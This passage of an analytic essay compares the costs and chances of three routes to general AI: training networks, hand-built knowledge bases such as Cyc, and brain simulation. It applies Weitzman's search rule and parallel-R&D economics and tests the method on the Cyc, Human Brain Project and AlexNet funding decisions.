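Even at the fastest rate, GPT-6 Astra remains below the median for short horizons. These conversions are rough because "in 2020 terms" assumes that somebody could have produced the same model in 2020 with enough extra computing. As Yudkowsky's example of Go shows, that may be false for abilities that depend on a new method. His example of a possible shortcut was a network made of specialised parts, only a few of which process each token. DeepSeek-V3 and many other large models are built this way, though he didn't expect much to come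 of it.

### Running a model, and letting it think for longer

Running a trained network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Running a model has therefore used as much computing as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. GPT-3 would reach that point after 900 billion tokens, which a popular chatbot can process quickly.

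The newest models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning for a 500-token reply, it uses 41 times as much computing as it would for the reply alone. Cotra's anchors don't account for this, because they estimate the computing needed to train a model that runs at a fixed speed. A developer can now get a better answer from the same model by letting it work longer or by running many copies. A hundred copies of the 200-billion-parameter network would together run at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, twice Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

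Estimates of how fast running costs are falling vary widely. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. For example, Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question, and that less than 18 months later the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for much less.

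Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in the prices that providers post per token. Adjusted for quality, these fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Both findings can be true, since Roodman looked for the cheapest model that reaches an old score, while buyers often want the newest model and let it reason at length. Zhu's index is also fragile, because leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the yearly rate by two-thirds.

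We can't use Roodman's 13-fold figure as a rate of progress in training, because it also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model is cheap to run, but someone first had to pay to train the large one.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is many times the cost of any single training run, so the formula alone would miss most of what a leading AI company pays for.

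### Which anchors the record has tested

The unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP was too low for ordinary networks. Llama 3 70B was trained with six times as much and was far from general AI. Cotra's adjusted median of 10²⁸ has done better, since GPT-6 Astra used somewhere around that much in 2020 terms and can do a good deal of skilled work. The model isn't transformative by her definition yet, though a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would take time to show even if the model could cause it.

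She doubted that a model costing between $30 million and $1 billion could be so valuable, because nobody had paid for one. That argument now looks weak because companies routinely pay such sums. Their reluctance in 2020 was poor evidence of what larger models would be worth.

The record counts most strongly against the medium horizon, the anchor she thought most likely. It implies that abilities used over hours or days need about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP of training. Models can already complete some programming tasks that take people hours, with at least 50,000 times less compute by the most generous row of the table above. Most of their training was on predicting the next token, so skills learned over short horizons seem to carry over to longer tasks better than she expected. The same evidence counts less strongly against the long horizon and the genome anchor, because both concern abilities such as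 learning a new profession over months, which nobody has yet shown a model can do as well as a person.

Developers may soon be able to test the short horizon. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run will reach 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms between late 2027 and the end of 2030, depending on how fast algorithms improve. It could take longer, because about a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

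No foreseeable computer will be powerful enough to test the evolution anchor. Today's computers could test Byrnes's version of the lifetime anchor, but nobody yet knows the algorithm it requires.

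## Choosing what to fund first under a limited budget

A funder needs costs in one unit to compare a knowledge base, a brain simulation and a training run, and money is the practical choice. The funder can then decide whether to start now or wait for cheaper computers, which approach to try first, and how many the budget allows.

### Putting a price on each cost

| Cost | Price | Example |
|---|---|---|
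| Running compute | $1 buys 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s of peak speed | A human brain simulation at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, using 1 percent of peak: $11 billion |
| Compute to build | $1 rents 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, at 40 percent of peak | A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP: $230 million |
| Memory | $325,000 per terabyte, on H100 chips | 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain: $0.3 to $1 billion |
| Human labour | $100,000 per person-year | The 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc: $200 million |
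| Data or measurement | No standard price | A map of a mouse brain: $100 million to over $70 billion |

The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. This measure is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so dividing by 16 gives the peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The price covers only the chips, not the servers, building or electricity.

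Rent covers those extras, so it is the better price to use for a job that runs once. Renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, according to 정's Korean news story *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026).

Adding up the rows would count some chips twice, because the same chips provide both the memory and the processing speed for a simulated brain. The funder needs only enough chips to meet the larger requirement. With event-driven updating and the simplest neurons, enough chips for the speed would cost a few million dollars, but enough for the memory would cost at least $300 million. The same chips could also fit the model to recordings, which would take about four months by the earlier estimate.

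Each figure should stay a range until the end of the calculation. If a cost is the product of three numbers, each of which could be wrong by a factor of 3, the total could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. Independent errors usually partly cancel, however, so the standard method is to square the logarithms of the three factors, add them, take the square root, and convert back from logarithms. This gives a more realistic error factor of about 6.7. When costs are added instead of multiplied, the largest one mostly determines the total. A better estimate of chip costs is therefore of little use to a brain simulation project if mapping the brain could cost anywhere from $20 billion to $400 billion.

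### How fast computing gets cheaper

Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (uncertainty range 1.4 to 2.3 years). Nvidia's GB300, which buyers began to receive in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

Performance per dollar has grown unevenly, though. It rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

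GPU rents rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 percent rise for the H100 and attributed it to surging demand for AI products. The September price of $3.28 was 22 percent higher than a month before, so a funder who put off a rented job from August to September paid that much more for it. Later in September, the cloud company Nebius announced increases of 17 to 21 percent for selected Nvidia chips, its second round in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. Newer chips can do more per dollar even while a shortage raises the rent of every chip.

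### Whether to wait

Some calculations are so long that starting later finishes them sooner. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when this happens. (A footnote adds that the paper took two days to write.) Suppose a job would take *T* years on the best computer the budget can buy today. If the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a computer bought *t* years from now will be 2^(t/1.5) times as fast. The time until the job is finished, including the wait, is

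total time = t + T × 2^(−t/1.5)

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, each month of waiting shortens a computing job by about 3.85 percent. Waiting saves time overall only if that reduction is more than a month, which requires a job longer than 26 months. A shorter job will finish earliest if it starts immediately, while a longer one will finish earliest if the buyer waits for a computer that can do it in 26 months.

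The exact threshold is 1.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or 2.16 years, and the best wait is 2.16 × ln(T/2.16). For a job that would take 1,000 years if started now, the logarithm of 1,000/2.16 is 6.14, so the best wait is 13.3 years. The job then runs for 2.2 years and finishes 15.4 years from now.

The table compares the 18-month doubling with the 1.7 years that Epoch AI measured, which raises the threshold to about 29 months.

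| Length of job on today's computer | Best wait, 18-month doubling | Total time | Best wait, 1.7-year doubling | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | none | 2 years | none | 2 years |
| 3 years | 0.7 years | 2.9 years | 0.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years | 3.4 years | 5.9 years |
| 100 years | 8.3 years | 10.5 years | 9.1 years | 11.5 years |
| 1,000 years | 13.3 years | 15.4 years | 14.7 years | 17.2 years |

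Near the threshold the gain is tiny. By waiting eight months, the owner of a three-year job finishes about seven weeks early.

The formula assumes that the funder buys one computer and keeps it. A funder who rents can start today and move the job to newer machines as they appear. If speed doubles every 18 months for the same yearly rent, the thousand-year job would finish in 13.3 years, two years sooner than if the funder waited to buy. But the funder would pay rent for 13.3 years instead of 2.2, about six times as much, and the first five years would complete only 2 percent of the work.

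The doubling time should also be that of whatever resource limits the job. For brain simulations that is usually memory bandwidth, which takes about three years to double. At that rate, waiting gets a job done sooner only if it would take more than about 4.3 years when started now. Some waiting may be unavoidable, since the biggest data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). *Simulations* (2012), which gives the same waiting formula, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail. A plan to wait 13 years depends much more on the law continuing to hold than a plan to wait one year.

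### When progress comes from research

Most buyers can wait for faster chips without delaying them, because no single buyer affects the industry much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result, with halving times of six to eight months. Putting eight months into the waiting formula lowers the threshold to less than a year. But these improvements depend on companies running experiments, so there wouldn't be any if every company waited for better algorithms.

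Waiting for a field to advance delays progress most when the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a funder who could pay for a few hundred more would delay much of the field's progress by waiting. Waiting also doesn't make a hand-entered knowledge base cheaper, because most of its cost is wages.

When progress depends on research, the funder has to decide whether to pay for research before the main project. Suppose a project costs $1 billion, and a $50 million research programme has an even chance of finding a method that halves the cost. Doing the research first lowers the expected total to $800 million, made up of $50 million for the research and an average of $750 million for the project. The research is worthwhile if it costs less than its chance of success times the saving, which here comes to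 $250 million. If Yudkowsky is right that general AI needs less computing as its builders understand more, such research could cut the cost by far more than half.

### Which approach to try first

After deciding to start now, the funder has to choose the order in which to fund the routes. The figures below are assumptions for a worked example, and nobody has measured the chances of success.

| Approach | Cost | Chance of success | Cost-to-probability ratio |
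|---|---|---|---|
| Training a network | $2 billion | 10% | $20 billion |
| Hand-entered knowledge base | $0.5 billion | 1% | $50 billion |
| Brain simulation | $20 billion | 10% | $200 billion |

The costs are at least plausible. The knowledge base gets two and a half times what Cyc cost, and the training budget is several times that of today's largest runs. The $20 billion for a brain simulation is near the bottom of Schons's "tens of billions" and would be enough only if mapping became much cheaper.

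Suppose that a success is worth the same whichever approach produces it, that the approaches succeed or fail independently, and that the funder stops after the first success. Then the expected cost is lowest if the funder divides each approach's cost by its probability of success and tries the approaches in order, starting with the lowest result.

Suppose one approach costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, and another costs *b* and succeeds with probability *q*. Starting with the first approach costs *a*, plus *b* if it fails, so the expected cost is *a* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The opposite order has an expected cost of *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. The first order therefore has the lower expected cost when *qa* < *pb*, or equivalently when *a*/*p* < *b*/*q*.

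With more than two approaches, we can compare any neighbouring pair in the same way, because swapping the two doesn't change what the funder expects to spend before or after the pair. Any order that isn't sorted by ratio contains a neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping those two lowers the expected cost.

| Order | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Training, knowledge base, simulation | $20.27 billion |
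| Knowledge base, training, simulation | $20.30 billion |
| Training, simulation, knowledge base | $20.41 billion |
| Knowledge base, simulation, training | $22.08 billion |
| Simulation, training, knowledge base | $22.21 billion |
| Simulation, knowledge base, training | $22.23 billion |

All six orders have a 19.8 percent chance of at least one success, because the funder in this example is willing to pay for all three attempts. Trying training before simulation saves almost $2 billion on average, but trying it before the knowledge base saves only about $30 million, so the order of training and the knowledge base matters little.

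The knowledge base would be funded first if its chance of success were above 2.5 percent, since $0.5 billion divided by 0.025 is $20 billion. It would also be funded first at a 1 percent chance if it cost less than $200 million. The cost could be that low if language models wrote the assertions and people only checked them (about $83 million by the earlier estimate), but assertions produced that way might not have even a 1 percent chance of leading to general AI.

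### Weitzman's rule

The ranking is a special case of a result in economics. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined a searcher, Pandora, with several closed boxes. Each box costs something to open and contains an unknown reward, and she can keep only the best reward she finds. Weitzman showed that she can give each box a score, called its reservation price, based only on that box. She should open the boxes in order of score, highest first, and stop when her best reward exceeds the score of every box still closed.

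A box's score is the size of the guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If every box contains either nothing or the same prize *R*, the score is R − c/p, where *c* is the cost of opening the box and *p* is the chance that the prize is inside. The box with the lowest ratio of cost to probability then has the highest score. Weitzman notes that searching in order of this ratio was already a well-known way to look for a lost object.

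The score also shows when to stop, which the ranking alone does not. If general AI were worth $100 billion to the funder, the scores would be $80 billion for training, $50 billion for the knowledge base and minus $100 billion for the simulation, so the funder should try the first two and then stop. An approach's ratio is also the smallest prize that justifies trying it, so the simulation is worth trying only if the funder values success at more than $200 billion.

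When prizes differ, it can be best to start with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop one or both of two production processes, alpha and omega, but will use only the better one. Alpha costs 15 and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20 percent chance of saving 240 and an 80 percent chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10 percent per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. But starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, slightly more than the 55.9 from starting with alpha.

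Omega is the better place to start because a success would end the search, while alpha would still be available if omega failed. Alpha's reliability makes it more useful as a fallback than as a first choice. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a similar example in which a searcher who opened the apparently better box first would then open the other one whatever she found.

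For general AI, this means a brain simulation could come first for funding if it were worth $180 billion more than a trained network, which is the difference between their ratios. Someone who wants to preserve a particular person's mind might value it that highly.

### What a fixed budget changes

So far the funder could afford all three attempts, but a funder with $3 billion can't afford the simulation. Training and the knowledge base together cost $2.5 billion, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or 10.9 percent.

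| Budget | Best choice | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 to $2 billion | Knowledge base | 1% |
| $2 to $2.5 billion | Training | 10% |
| $2.5 to $22 billion | Training and knowledge base | 10.9% |
| $22 to $22.5 billion | Training and simulation | 19% |
| $22.5 billion or more | All three | 19.8% |

Between $2.5 billion and $22 billion, a larger budget doesn't improve the chance of success. A funder with $10 billion should look for a fourth approach, or a smaller project that makes one of these three cheaper or more likely to succeed. Training a second network the same way wouldn't add another independent 10 percent chance, because if the first failed, the second would probably fail for the same reason.

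The ratio can also mislead when the budget is fixed. Suppose the knowledge base had a 3 percent chance of success, which would put it first with a ratio of $17 billion. A funder with exactly $2 billion who started there would have $1.5 billion left, which isn't enough to pay for training. Spending the full $2 billion on training would give a 10 percent chance of success instead of 3 percent.

Weitzman makes the same point about a searcher who may open only some of the boxes. Choosing which boxes to open is then a separate problem, and a hard one when there are many. With three approaches there are only eight combinations, so the funder can list them all, drop those that exceed the budget, and keep the one most likely to succeed. The ratio again gives the cheapest order within that combination. Trying training first, and the knowledge base only if training fails, costs $2.45 billion on average.

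### When to try several approaches at once

Trying approaches one after another saves money if an early success makes the later attempts unnecessary. But the first attempt in this example has a 90% chance of failing, in which case the funder must pay for the second anyway. Starting training and the knowledge base together costs $2.5 billion, only $50 million more than the average cost of trying them in turn. If the knowledge base takes five years to build, the extra $50 million is a cheap way to avoid a likely delay. Starting the simulation at the same time as the other two adds much more, raising the total from an average of $20.27 billion to a certain $22.5 billion.

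The economist Richard Nelson studied this choice at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. The summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel projects when the desired advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through a fighter aircraft example from Nelson's 1961 article. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Testing then shows whether the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months, or poor, in which case it needs $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. Scherer added the last row of the table, in which the Air Force builds a new prototype only if the previous one is poor.

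| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second prototype costs only $10 million and makes it less likely that the Air Force ends up with a poor design. Building them one after the other is cheaper still but takes 15 months longer, so it is the better plan only if the Air Force would pay less than about half a million dollars to have the aircraft a month sooner.

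Scherer also simulated research programmes in which each trial had only a 1 percent chance of success. Splitting the trials into two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, because a success in the first round made the second unnecessary. Adding more rounds increased profit only slightly. A funder with many small ideas that are each unlikely to work could try a large batch first, and a second only if the first fails.

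Early rankings can be wrong, which is another reason to keep several approaches going. Scherer notes that the American atomic bomb programme began with five methods of producing bomb material, and that their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the programme cancelled its centrifuge plant less than a year later.

### When a pilot is the better purchase

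Nelson's prototypes were worthwhile because they were cheap and their results changed what the Air Force did next. For brain simulation, the natural equivalent is to first emulate a small animal such as a worm or fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a success would also help justify the much larger investment in emulating mammals.

Suppose a full project has a 10 percent chance of success, and a pilot for it costs $100 million. The pilot has an 80 percent chance of giving a good result if the full project would succeed, and a 20 percent chance if it would fail. The pilot then gives a good result 26 percent of the time (8 percent from projects that would succeed and 18 percent from those that would fail). A good result raises the project's chance of success to 8/26, or 31 percent, and a bad one lowers it to 2.7 percent.

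If the funder goes ahead only after a good pilot result, the expected cost falls from $20 billion to $5.3 billion, while the chance of success falls only from 10 percent to 8, so the cost-to-probability ratio drops from $200 billion to $66 billion. That is still higher than the ratio for the knowledge base, but a funder with $3 billion could fund training and the knowledge base and have enough left for the pilot. A good result might persuade somebody else to pay for the full project.

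A pilot is useless if the funder would go ahead whatever it showed, unless it also taught the builders how to do the work better. After a bad result, the simulation's ratio would be $740 billion, but a funder who had enough money and thought general AI was worth trillions would still try it. Before paying $100 million for the pilot, a funder should therefore write down which result would make them cancel the project, and if none would, spend the money on the project itself. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies searchers who may take a box without looking inside, as a funder does by skipping the pilot, and finds that both the best order and the best time to stop can differ from Weitzman's.

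### When the estimate decides nothing

The calculations above assume that training costs $2 billion. Suppose instead that the cost is between $0.5 billion and $8 billion, with each doubling in that range equally likely. The chance that it fits within $3 billion is then about 65 percent. If an unfinished project is worthless, the chance that training succeeds within the budget falls from 10 percent to 6.5 percent. The funder should then first try to narrow the range, or choose a project that is still useful if the money runs out. A half-funded training run can produce a smaller model, and half of Cyc was still a usable database. Half a map of a brain is probably of little use for emulating that brain, though it might be useful to neuroscientists.

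Wide ranges can also make the order uncertain. If the costs of training and the knowledge base could each be up to four times higher or lower, their ratios run from $5 billion to $80 billion and from $12.5 billion to $200 billion, respectively. Assuming again that each doubling is equally likely, and that the two errors are independent, the knowledge base has about a 22 percent chance of belonging first.

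The probabilities are even less certain than the costs. No one has a record of past attempts at general AI to calculate a success rate from, and someone who estimates 1 percent could easily have said 3. The order changes at 2.5 percent, so the estimate can't settle whether to fund training or the knowledge base first.

Even if a $20 billion simulation were certain to work, its ratio of cost to probability of success would be $20 billion, the same as for training with a 10 percent chance. With these costs and equal prizes, anyone who gives training at least a 10 percent chance should therefore fund it before the simulation, however optimistic they are about brain simulation. Someone who gives the simulation a 10 percent chance should still fund training first unless they give training less than a 1 percent chance. Looking for thresholds like these is more useful than arguing about exact probabilities,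 because people who disagree about a probability may still be on the same side of the threshold.

Linked failures are harder to deal with. If two approaches depend on the same unproven idea, the second adds less than it appears to. Funding both would give a 10 percent chance if the knowledge base could succeed only in cases where training also succeeds, and 11 percent if they could never both succeed. The answer of 10.9 percent is safe enough, because the knowledge base adds at most one percentage point.

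The link matters a great deal for the simulation. Adding the simulation to training raises the chance of success from 10 percent to anywhere between 10 and 20 percent, depending on how the two are linked, so the extra $20 billion could double the chance or leave it unchanged. Counting neurons or FLOP can't show which. The link might even favour the simulation, because if training failed for lack of something that brains have and today's networks don't, copying a brain would look more promising.

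Weitzman suggests that, other things being equal, it is probably better to first open a box whose contents give information about the others, though he says this is difficult to turn into a simple rule. A fly emulation might be such a box, because learning which details of neurons matter would also help researchers estimate how much computing the human brain's functions require.

### By-products, safety and ethics

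An attempt that fails to produce general AI may still be useful. Moravec pointed out that reasoning programs were already worth their cost and that neural models might have medical uses. Zanichelli and colleagues add that doctors could test treatments more quickly and cheaply on a simulated brain. The simplest way to include by-products is to subtract their expected value from the cost. If brain simulation work were worth $5 billion to medicine whatever the outcome, its net cost would be $15 billion and its ratio would be $150 billion.

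For trained networks the correction may be much larger, because companies can sell each model while they work on the next. If the sales cover the cost, the ratio is zero or negative and the approach goes first, however small its chance of reaching general AI. Weitzman recognised this exception to his rule, writing that it may be best to begin with a cheap, low-risk project that provides modest benefits during the rest of the search, even if nobody expects it to be the final choice.

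Accident risk can also reverse the order. Weitzman mentions in a footnote that his formula can include a chance that opening a box causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and destroys all the rewards. If general AI is worth $1 trillion, the scores without this risk are $980 billion for training a network and $950 billion for building the knowledge base. If training had a 1 percent chance of such an accident and the knowledge base had none, the score for training would fall to about $890 billion and the knowledge base would go first. At a risk of 0.3 percent, the two scores would be about equal. The formula understates the danger because it counts only the loss of future rewards, not harm to people.

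A human-scale brain simulation might have experiences. If so, a badly fitted model could suffer, and the builders would probably run many such models before they got one right. Moravec expected ethical hurdles to slow the use of neural simulations as they approached human scale, which would add cost and time. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics out of their report, so a funder who relies on its hardware figures has to consider it separately. Any monetary value assigned to possible suffering would be little better than a guess. It makes more sense to decide before the first large run which experiments are unacceptable regardless of cost, and then compare the costs of the rest.

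## Testing the method on past funding choices

Funders in 2026 must choose between these routes without knowing the outcome. We can test the calculations on two earlier choices of this kind: an American consortium's decision to back Cyc in 1984 and the European Union's selection of the Human Brain Project in 2013. For each, we ask which choice an estimate based on the figures of the time would have supported, and compare it with what happened.

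### The mid-1980s: one affordable route

Cyc's first funder was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Ten American companies founded MCC because they feared foreign competition, including Japan's Fifth Generation project. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?* reports that each company paid $500,000 to join and then subscribed to particular research projects. Multinational Monitor (1984) gave MCC's projected budget as $50 million to $100 million a year.

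To price the alternative, we can use Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991), which estimated the retina's work at a billion computations per second, about the power of a Cray-2 supercomputer, and the whole brain's at ten thousand times as much. A Cray-2 sold for $12 million to $17 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *Smaller and Faster*.

| Route | Estimate | Cost | Years of MCC's entire budget |
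|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-entered knowledge base | 1,000 to 3,000 person-years | $100 million to $300 million | 1 to 6 |
| Program that matches the brain's functions | 10,000 Cray-2s | $120 billion to $170 billion | 1,200 to 3,400 |

Cray Research made only 27 of these machines. Simulating every neuron would have taken even more computing, and a brain-sized network that learned at a human pace would have needed all 10,000 machines for decades. Even if Moravec's figure were a hundred times too high, the computers would have cost MCC at least twelve years of its budget.

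MCC couldn't have used exactly these numbers in 1984, because Moravec credits his estimate to a 1988 book and the Cray-2 came out in 1985. But Moravec had already argued in the 1970s that computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow, so MCC could have reached the same conclusion.

Waiting would have meant a long delay. Moravec thought that computers improved a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a brain's worth of computing would have cost as much as one Cray-2 by about 2012. The price fell much further than that, partly because people began to use mass-market graphics cards for scientific work. By 2012, seven cards at about $500 each had a combined peak speed of 10¹³ FLOP/s. But nobody had a program that could achieve general intelligence with that much computing.

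So the knowledge base was the only route MCC could afford, and it needed an organisation of about MCC's size. MIT Technology Review's *The Cost of Common Sense* reports that Lenat feared the work would take him and half a dozen graduate students more than a lifetime. He was right by the Stanford estimate, which implies that seven people would need between 140 and 430 years.

I think MCC's decision to start was reasonable. MCC could afford the cost, a partial result would still be a usable database, and the plan included an early test of whether the number of new common-sense entries per encyclopedia article would fall as predicted.

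The case for continuing was much weaker. Moravec reported that by 1991 the project expected to need over 100 million logical sentences. At 80 minutes each, entering them would take $6.7 billion of labour, or at least 67 years of MCC's entire budget. The calculation that supported funding Cyc in 1984 would therefore no longer have supported it by about 1990, unless the staff could show that entry was getting much faster or that the program was beginning to learn by itself. Cyc stayed at MCC until the mid-1990s.

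Cyc never became the machine Lenat had set out to build, one that could learn whatever people know. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes the useful but more limited products that Lucid, a company set up to sell Cyc's knowledge, was then developing. One was a personal assistant, and another let doctors find patients for clinical studies by typing a question.

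The low estimate also left out perception and movement. Moravec thought imitating rational thought was "only about one millionth of the problem", so MCC may have been comparing an estimate for a small part of the problem with one for the whole.

### 2013: the Human Brain Project

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference audience that he could simulate the human brain within ten years (*The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise*, 2019). In January 2013, the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project and one other of six finalists to receive up to €1 billion each over ten years. The other finalists included a plan for robot companions (CORDIS, *Flagships of Science*), which was close to the route Moravec favoured. None of the six centred on training neural networks.

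Markram had set out his plan in 2012, in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*. He expected the first simulations of a human brain by about 2020, when supercomputers would reach 10¹⁸ operations per second. He thought money would probably be the main limit.

**Computing.** Markram wrote that 10¹⁵ operations per second were enough to model a rat brain of 200 million neurons at the level of cells, which allows 5 million operations per second for each neuron. The detailed simulation of a mouse cortex on Fugaku later used about 26 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second, roughly 5,000 times as many. A funder could have noticed the problem in 2013, because Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 table gave 10²² FLOP/s for a human brain at this level of detail, ten thousand times the speed of the computer Markram was waiting for. That computer might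 still have run the simulation, but very slowly.

Markram accepted that nobody could measure all of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. At the first worm connectome's cost of $16,500 per neuron, mapping a human brain would have cost over a quadrillion dollars. He planned instead to discover the rules by which brains grow and use them to generate realistic wiring.

His main evidence was a model of a newborn rat's cortical column, a cylinder of brain tissue with a few tens of thousands of cells. When his team gave the model a simulated electrical pulse in 2008, activity spread between its layers and oscillated much as it does in living slices. The result was real, but it didn't show that the column could do anything useful or that the approach would work for a whole brain.

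The decision therefore depended mostly on whether rules for predicting the brain's wiring could replace a map of it, and the team could not determine that by estimating computing costs. A pilot could have helped. For example, the team could have used its rules to predict the wiring of a small piece of mouse brain, and a separate group could then have mapped the piece and compared the map with the prediction.

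The competition may also have encouraged overconfidence. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". A funder who picks the boldest of several proposals will often pick the one whose team has most overestimated its chances of success.

### The protest and the results

The project's leaders soon cut much of its research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. In July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists signed the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They called the approach overly narrow, criticised the management and asked for a transparent review. If the review failed to fix the problems, they wanted the money to go to grants for individual researchers, and they pledged not to apply for the project's partner funding. Zach Mainen, a signatory, said the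 project did "not have a realistic plan for understanding brain function", according to Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*.

A 27-member mediation committee reported in 2015. Among other things, it recommended that the project set concrete goals it could reach in time, concentrate on fewer activities, and bring back cognitive neuroscience (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*). The board replaced the three-person executive committee, and the project gradually shifted its focus to shared data, software and computing services for brain researchers, now called EBRAINS.

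The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. It had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Its researchers had produced an atlas with detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, a map of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons, and two kinds of brain-inspired computer. They had also started a trial with 356 patients in 11 French hospitals to test whether personalised brain models can help surgeons find where seizures begin.

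Pipa and colleagues, who assessed the project for the European Commission, say it transformed several fields of research. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, was more critical, saying, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Both can be right, because the project was useful to neuroscience and medicine but failed to simulate a human brain.

The main obstacle was missing wiring data, not the one Markram named. The project received less than promised, but even the full billion wouldn't have bought that data. Supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, only about two years later than he expected. The two Chinese teams that have since simulated 86 billion neurons had enough computing, but their models don't produce intelligent behaviour.

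### Two graphics cards in 2012

A few months before the European Commission announced its choice, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a trained network in the ImageNet contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The Toronto entry was wrong 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry.

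Their network had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training it took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards, which cost about $500 each. If the cards ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which costs roughly a dollar to rent today. The winning entry combined seven such networks, so it took several times as much computing. A single network, which was wrong about 18 percent of the time, would still have won easily.

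The graphics cards were only a small part of the full cost. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had created the ImageNet collection by paying tens of thousands of online workers to label pictures, and researchers had spent decades developing the training method.

The result would have made it hard to justify moving a billion euros in Brussels, because it came from only one contest and recognising photographs is far from general AI. But a thousandth of the planned budget would have bought more than two thousand such cards, so testing whether larger networks and more data kept improving the results would have been a very cheap pilot. A funder could have found it worthwhile without expecting it to succeed.

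### Where the money goes in 2026

Spending on the different routes now varies so much that rough figures are enough to compare them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by the estimate given earlier. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including related fields. At $100,000 per person-year, 500 people would cost $50 million a year, which Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in about eleven hours. The EU is granting €38 million for the further development of EBRAINS from 2024 to 2026. Cyc cost an average of about $5 million a year over its first four decades.

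A new entrant with $5 million can't compete on the size of a training run, but could still try several things.

- **Test a new way of learning.** The 3 × 10²³ FLOP that GPT-3 took would now cost about $700,000 to rent. That is enough to compare a new method with the standard one at several network sizes. If its advantage grows with size, a larger company may pay for the next step.
- **Add learning to a simulated fly.** The simulation needs only one chip, so most of the money could go to experiments on how fly synapses change.
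- **Create a standard test for brain emulations.** Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field lacks agreed criteria, and suggest testing how an emulation behaves in a body and how it responds to controlled disturbances.
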